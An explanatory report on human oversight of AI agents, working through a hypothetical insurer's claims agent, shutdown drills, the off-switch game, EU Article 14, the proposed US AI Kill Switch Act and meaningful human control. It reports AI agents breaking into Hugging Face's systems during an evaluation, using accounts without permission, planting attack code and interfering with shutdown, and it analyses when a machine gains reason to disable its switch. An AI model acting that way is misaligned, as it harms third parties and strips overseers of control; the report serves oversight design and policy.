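OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Noticing took 12 minutes and stopping took two and a half hours, whereas at the insurer noticing was the slower step. If the staff member had used a working 35-second switch as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within 16 minutes. Control Room therefore addresses a weakness that OpenAI had.

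Being able to stop the agents would have made little difference in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from.

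### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI also stopped parts of its research for longer periods in 2026. Much of the stopped research involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Type of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Late July, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Pause |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Pause, with no end date |
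| 20 September | The run in which the agent reached the internet | Shutdown of one job |
| Announced 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Pause |
| Announced 25 September | Training of the model involved in the incident | Permanent stop |

OpenAI announced a two-week training pause in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the pause to late July, so the company announced it roughly when it ended. OpenAI also withdrew permissions by tightening network access and other limits across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

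The first pause was narrower than the second. OpenAI presented it as a pause in training, although the July attack had begun in a test. The September pause explicitly included evaluations, but accounts differ on what else it stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a halt to running the most capable models with tools, but an OpenAI employee quoted by Kahn said that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which would include answering a question in plain text. An assessor should ask which of the two a pause covers, because a model without tools can do far less outside its own conversation.

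OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives 1 October as the end of the second pause. Neither pause shows how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from its customers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that OpenAI's research settings differ from those in which customers use its models. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is better evidence of how quickly a company can withdraw a model from customers. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to complete it.

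A pause also protects people only while it lasts. An agent reached the internet again about a month after OpenAI announced new safeguards. Kahn takes this as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping some systems abruptly is dangerous. A chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, and cutting the power can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut it down in a set order. Perez argues that agents pose a similar problem, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

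If the insurer's agent stops after paying a claim but before recording the payment, it might pay the claim again after a restart. To check for this, the tester can stop the agent halfway through a batch of test claims and compare the payments, letters and records for each claim. The tester should do this several times, because the result depends on which step the agent has reached when it stops.

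An agent can also leave things behind on other people's systems. OpenAI describes a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which the model used real external accounts without permission and put attack code on a server on the public internet. The setup didn't work, but ending the model's run would not by itself have removed it. The institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That is a useful benchmark for the insurer because it includes more than stopping the model.

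Some effects are easy to reverse. The insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim, although the claimant may have gone without money in the meantime. The insurer may never recover a wrong payment, however, which is why the insurer in the earlier example holds each payment for an hour. Finding the mistakes also takes time. At 6 minutes each, checking the 268 claims from the faulty weekend would take about 27 hours, most of the reviewers' working week.

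Claimants depend on the agent, so while it is switched off those reviewers would also have to handle incoming claims. They could handle only about a third of them, and the backlog would grow by about 670 a week. A head of claims who knows this may take longer than two hours to decide whether to stop the agent. The drill should therefore continue until the service is running again, and the insurer should settle beforehand who may restart the agent and what evidence they need.

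Two recent cases suggest that restarting in stages is practical. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government, then gradually restored access to its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in unexpected ways. OpenAI then built new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

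### The off-switch game

So far, the switch has been independent of the agent. But a capable agent might be able to disable its own switch, so it matters whether its design gives it a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model. A machine can take an action at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

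Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6, and −10 otherwise.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person's choice shows whether the action is good. A person who makes no mistakes presses the switch only when the action is bad, so the machine keeps the gain from good actions and avoids the loss from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

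People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice a proportion *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad, then:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the person errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the machine does better by bypassing the person. This break-even rate equals the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A machine that was 95% sure the action was good would therefore stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time, and one that was completely certain would defer only to someone who never erred.

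A machine that is certain of its judgment can be right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But misplaced certainty is dangerous, because the machine will resist correction when it needs correcting.

Wrongly stopping good actions can give the machine a reason to disable the switch, but wrongly allowing bad ones alone cannot. If the person stops every bad action but also more than two thirds of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 2, the value of acting at once. If the person allows every action, good or bad, waiting is worth 2, so the machine gains nothing by disabling the switch. A machine may therefore leave its switch alone even when its overseer never uses it.

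The insurer's figures show how small the incentive to defer can be. Suppose a correct recommendation is worth +10 if it takes effect, a wrong one is worth −10, and any recommendation that reviewers change counts as 0. In month 1, acting alone would be worth 9 per claim and deferring to the reviewers 9.1. For the 100 difficult claims in month 12, acting alone would be worth 6 per claim and deferring 7. The incentive is larger for the difficult claims because the agent is right less often, which fits the general finding that uncertainty encourages deference.

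These results depend on strong assumptions. The person's choice has to reflect what is good for them. If the machine treats being switched off as a random event, it learns nothing from it and has no reason to preserve the switch. The model also covers only a single decision, includes no penalty for waiting, and makes the person the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then make the decision itself.

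Their more detailed results assume that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. This criticism doesn't affect the example above, which needs neither assumption.

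Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces its value to the person, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A practical objection, then, is that a company selling agents might be tempted to make them too confident. The most serious objection is that the game starts with a machine whose goal is the person's benefit. It shows how such a machine would treat its off switch, but not how to build one or how to tell whether the insurer's agent is one.

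In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez concludes that a shutdown must rely on controls that the agent can't change, disable or get around. The insurer's IT department should therefore test the shutdown using the agent's own account, to confirm that the account can't restart the agent, edit the list of servers or restore a revoked permission.

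## What laws and standards require to be shown

Drills and planted errors show a company how well people can oversee its AI, but a regulator may require different evidence. Most rules on human oversight require that somebody have a particular power, and few specify how well that person must be able to use it. Manheim and Homewood think the company should therefore identify each risk, describe the supervision that addresses it, and explain why that supervision is enough.

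### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article's fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column gives evidence that an assessor could reasonably ask the insurer for, though the Act does not prescribe it.

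| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies | Supervisors spot planted faults using their normal screens |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Reviewers explain what a recommendation is based on and what it leaves out |
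| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Logged overrides, including some for claims the agent settled alone |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure | A timed drill, with a check for half-finished payments |

The clause on over-reliance is the easiest to satisfy formally, because a company could cite a slide from a training course as evidence. But awareness of over-reliance may not change what people do, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment with a biased AI suggested.

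The insurer would have more trouble meeting the clause on override. In month 12, its reviewers can override the agent on only 100 claims a week. The clause also allows people to reverse an output afterwards, so the insurer might argue that its complaints process covers the other 900. That argument is weak for claims paid by mistake, because the people who receive the money rarely complain.

None of the five clauses sets a numerical requirement, such as a time limit for stopping the system. The only number in Article 14 is in its fifth paragraph, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. The real gain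 would probably be smaller, because both are likely to miss the same difficult cases.

The organisation that uses a high-risk system has duties too. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that built its own agent would have both sets of duties if the agent were high-risk. It probably isn't, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling car and home claims. The insurer could still use the five clauses as a checklist.

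These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on the Digital Omnibus, an amending package that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts, which already have their own EU safety rules.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act, including prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed their original 2025 deadline and then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without a listed standard, each provider has to work out what "effectively"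 means. Manheim and Homewood worry that the Act treats oversight as effective without giving evidence or defining what it requires. They cite Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and the transfer of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification on controllability, covers the state of a system in more detail than Article 14 does. It requires a system to show its state and carry out instructions. It also covers the process and cost of transferring control, how a system should react to uncertainty during a transfer, and how to verify all this. Following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a listed European standard would.

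An assessor can test a transfer by separately logging when the agent released each referred claim and when a named reviewer accepted it. Suppose the agent refers its 100 claims evenly around the clock and the reviewers work 40 hours a week. About 76 of those claims would arrive when nobody was there to accept them. This does little harm at the insurer, because a referred claim waits, but a car that released its steering with nobody ready to drive would be in immediate danger.

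The specification sets no universal limit on how long the gap may last, since a safe limit depends on what the system is doing. The insurer would have to choose its own limit and justify it. It should also record what each transfer requires, which for a difficult claim includes 20 minutes of reading.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's press release (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

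The bill itself would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), within 90 days of the bill becoming law, to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. DHS would only have to consider requiring more graduated measures, including throttling the model, disabling a single capability, and moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

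DHS could order a company to take any proportionate action once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
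- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario

In a loss-of-control scenario, as the bill defines it, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill's four examples are a system disobeying instructions where the stakes are high, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so a fairly minor case of an agent pursuing the wrong goal could qualify. The proportionality requirement for orders would limit what DHS could do about such a case, but wouldn't prevent it from acting.

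The bill sets more numbers than the other rules in this section.

| Subject | Number in the bill |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Computing power for development worth over $100 million |
| Companies covered | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |
| Reporting an incident | Within 15 days of learning of it |
| Asking DHS to reconsider an order | Within 48 hours, while the order stays in force |
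| DHS's answer | Within 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| Asking a court to review an order | Within 60 days |
| Penalty for most violations | Up to $2 million a day |
| Penalty for violating the emergency provisions | Up to $20 million a day |
| Time for the system to stop | None |

A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system. The largest penalty, for defying an order, could cost it more than 14 times that amount.

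The bill would require more evidence after an order than before one. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Before an emergency, the company would only have to "maintain a technical capability", and the bill doesn't require it to run a drill. DHS could require drills in its rules. Without them, it might not discover that a switch doesn't work until an emergency.

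The bill does not cover the insurer, which is far too small, but it might cover the company that supplies its model. If DHS ordered that company to shut the model down, the insurer's agent would stop too, perhaps without warning. The insurer's drills should therefore include losing the model.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If that doesn't happen, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

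### Who decides, what stops and when

Supporters say the bill fills a legal gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told reporters that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran said the bill is compatible with progress because AI should keep advancing while people remain able to control it.

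The government has already forced a shutdown without such a law. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare, called that legal authority plausible but the facts murky. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument as saying that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. This argument supports the case for a bill that at least defines the grounds for an order and allows an appeal.

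A later Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), is more sceptical of kill switches. It warns that who activates them, what they shut off and when this is justified "remain dangerously unclear". The bill is fairly clear about who decides, since it names the responsible official and those whom the official must consult. It is less clear about what gets shut off because it doesn't define "shut down", which leaves open whether an order would reach copies that customers run on their own servers.

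The bill's broad definition of loss of control could cover minor cases, while its exclusion for testing could leave out serious ones. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's new power. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the matter more safely by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test.

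Another objection is that the switch itself could be dangerous. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) compares it to a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The comparison is imperfect, since the company would keep the switch and DHS would have to send the company an order. Still, a switch that could cut off many hospitals or power companies at once would attract attackers. The bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure but sets no security standard for the switch.

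If a company refused to comply, the government might consider cutting its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and legally. Backup power also kept data centres running when they lost grid power in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system without working out how to stop it.

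### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea, "meaningful human control", a term popularised by the campaign group Article 36. Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that countries have not agreed on a definition, and that some consider the term too ambiguous for law. Diplomats at the UN also discuss its opposite, "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame.

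The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). **Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. **Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that they can be held morally responsible for its effects.

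Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An agent could settle 900 claims alone and still meet both conditions. A clerk who approved 1,000 claims without understanding them would fail the second. This is an advantage over the in-the-loop label, but it makes the idea harder to test.

The insurer could test tracking by changing one fact in a file. The recommendation should change if a burst pipe happened a day after the policy expired instead of a day before, but not if only the claimant's name is different. To test tracing, the assessor could ask whoever is responsible for the agent to predict its recommendations. The test should concentrate on the kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, because on ordinary claims someone who knew nothing about the agent could predict about 95% of its recommendations by always naming the correct decision.

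Researchers have also tried to turn the idea into measurements. Douer and Meyer proposed their human share, which measures a person's influence but not their understanding. A NATO research group instead used six dimensions of control to draft sample requirements for military systems. Boardman and McNeish reproduce these requirements, in which bracketed phrases such as "[sufficient time]" mark where each project must supply its own measurable criteria. The table lists what the insurer might measure.

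| Dimension | What the insurer could measure |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Which decisions a reviewer may make instead of the recommended one |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Which of the agent's actions a supervisor can block |
| Time to decide and act | Minutes between an alert and the payment leaving |
| Understanding of the situation | Share of planted faults that supervisors recognise |
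| Understanding of the system | Share of questions about the agent's current state that staff answer correctly |
| Ability to predict the system | Share of the agent's mistakes that staff predict |

The brackets make a project define "sufficient" before testing, but the project could choose figures that its system already meets. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the tests to involve users in live or simulated conditions, which provides better evidence than a design document. They also warn that people may control each system separately but lose control when several interact.

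The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". That judgment can come well before an attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that systems such as the Phalanx gun can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. A commander who decides when to switch such a gun to automatic has still exercised judgment.

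That could also be meaningful human control in the sense of tracking and tracing, so the two phrases are closer in meaning than they sound. In practice they differ in emphasis, since "control" raises the question of whether a person could have changed the outcome, whereas "judgment" can refer to a decision made hours before. Neither phrase sets a numerical standard, but the directive does specify a process for deciding what is appropriate, which requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, review by senior officials. ARI favours certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can see where each system is likely to fail.

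### A maturity model for supervision

Manheim and Homewood offer auditors and regulators a five-level scale for judging how well an organisation supervises its AI. They adapted it from part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model. The table condenses their descriptions.

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't define risks, or uses supervision without measuring it; publishes nothing about it |
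| 2 | Publicises some measures, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves important ones unaddressed |
| 3 | Publicly and correctly maps risks to supervision methods, but doesn't consider and monitor every important risk |
| 4 | Matches risks to suitable measures and publishes them, but only for some stages of the system's life or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Addresses all appropriate risks, publishes its measures before even internal use, and watches for new risks |

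The claims agent is at Level 1 in month 12. The insurer has reviewers and can pause the agent or shut it down, but it has never tested the pause or shutdown, measured how many errors the reviewers catch, or published anything. If it published its table of powers and called its reviewers a safeguard, it would reach only Level 2, because the reviewers don't address the risk of errors in the other 900 claims. To reach Level 3, it would have to admit this gap publicly and describe its supervision accurately.

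Month 1 is also at Level 1, although the reviewers then corrected 60% of the agent's errors, compared with 30% in month 12. The scale measures how well an organisation understands and documents its supervision, and an organisation can supervise well without documenting it. Manheim and Homewood say that any controls at Level 1 should count as "safety-washing", which seems too harsh for month 1. Their emphasis on publication is easier to defend, since a customer can't distinguish good undocumented supervision from none.

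They also suggest a simple measure for organisations that have nothing better: coverage × detection × remediation. The result depends on whether "coverage" means the share of claims reviewed or the share of errors those claims contain. In month 12, the reviewers see 10% of the claims and detect 75% of the errors in them, and every correction takes effect, so coverage of claims gives 0.1 × 0.75 × 1 = 7.5%. But those claims contain 40% of the agent's errors, so coverage of errors gives 0.4 × 0.75 × 1 = 30%, which is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewers correct. The insurer could calculate this second figure only if it also checked a random sample of the other 900 claims.

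### Should the law require a minimum?

A simpler kind of rule would set a minimum level of human involvement. Chan and colleagues list this among the decisions governments may face about AI systems that do AI research. Such minimums already exist in other areas, including the EU's two-person check and Utah's review of every prescription for the first 100 acne patients. A California law that took effect in 2025 allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny health coverage on the ground that a treatment isn't medically necessary.

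The usual objection to quotas is that they produce rubber-stamping. Suppose a law required people to read half of all claims before a decision. The insurer's reviewers now spend about 33 hours a week on 100 difficult claims, or 20 minutes each. If they had to read 500 in the same time, they would have 4 minutes for each. The insurer would meet the quota, but the reviewers would probably catch fewer errors in the claims that most needed attention. Ben Green's criticism that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools would apply to the quota too.

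Hiring more reviewers would prevent the rush, but it might not improve the decisions. Reading 400 more claims at 6 minutes each would take 40 hours a week. If the insurer chose these claims at random from the 900, they would contain about 13 errors. At their month 1 accuracy, the reviewers would correct about 8 of these errors and replace about 8 correct decisions with wrong ones, so the number of wrong decisions would stay about the same.

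A minimum number of people may still be worthwhile because it would keep more people in practice and available to take over, and a regulator could check it easily. It could also serve a political purpose in AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies needed far fewer researchers, a few people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with little to check them. More people would then be useful even if they caught no more errors, provided they were free to object.

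However, requiring people to read a fixed share of the work could discourage better methods of oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems can produce more detailed records than people do, and automated tools might oversee some work more effectively or cheaply than people. A company that had to spend its budget on human reading might invest less in such tools.

For catching errors, requiring a minimum result is therefore better than requiring a minimum number of reviews. A regulator could have an outside auditor choose errors and plant them across all 1,000 claims. The regulator would then require the insurer to correct at least half of them before they took effect. If the planted errors resembled the agent's real ones, the insurer would pass in month 1 by correcting 60% and fail in month 12 by correcting only 30%. The insurer could then decide whether to hire more reviewers,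 improve their tools or make the agent refer more of its doubtful claims.
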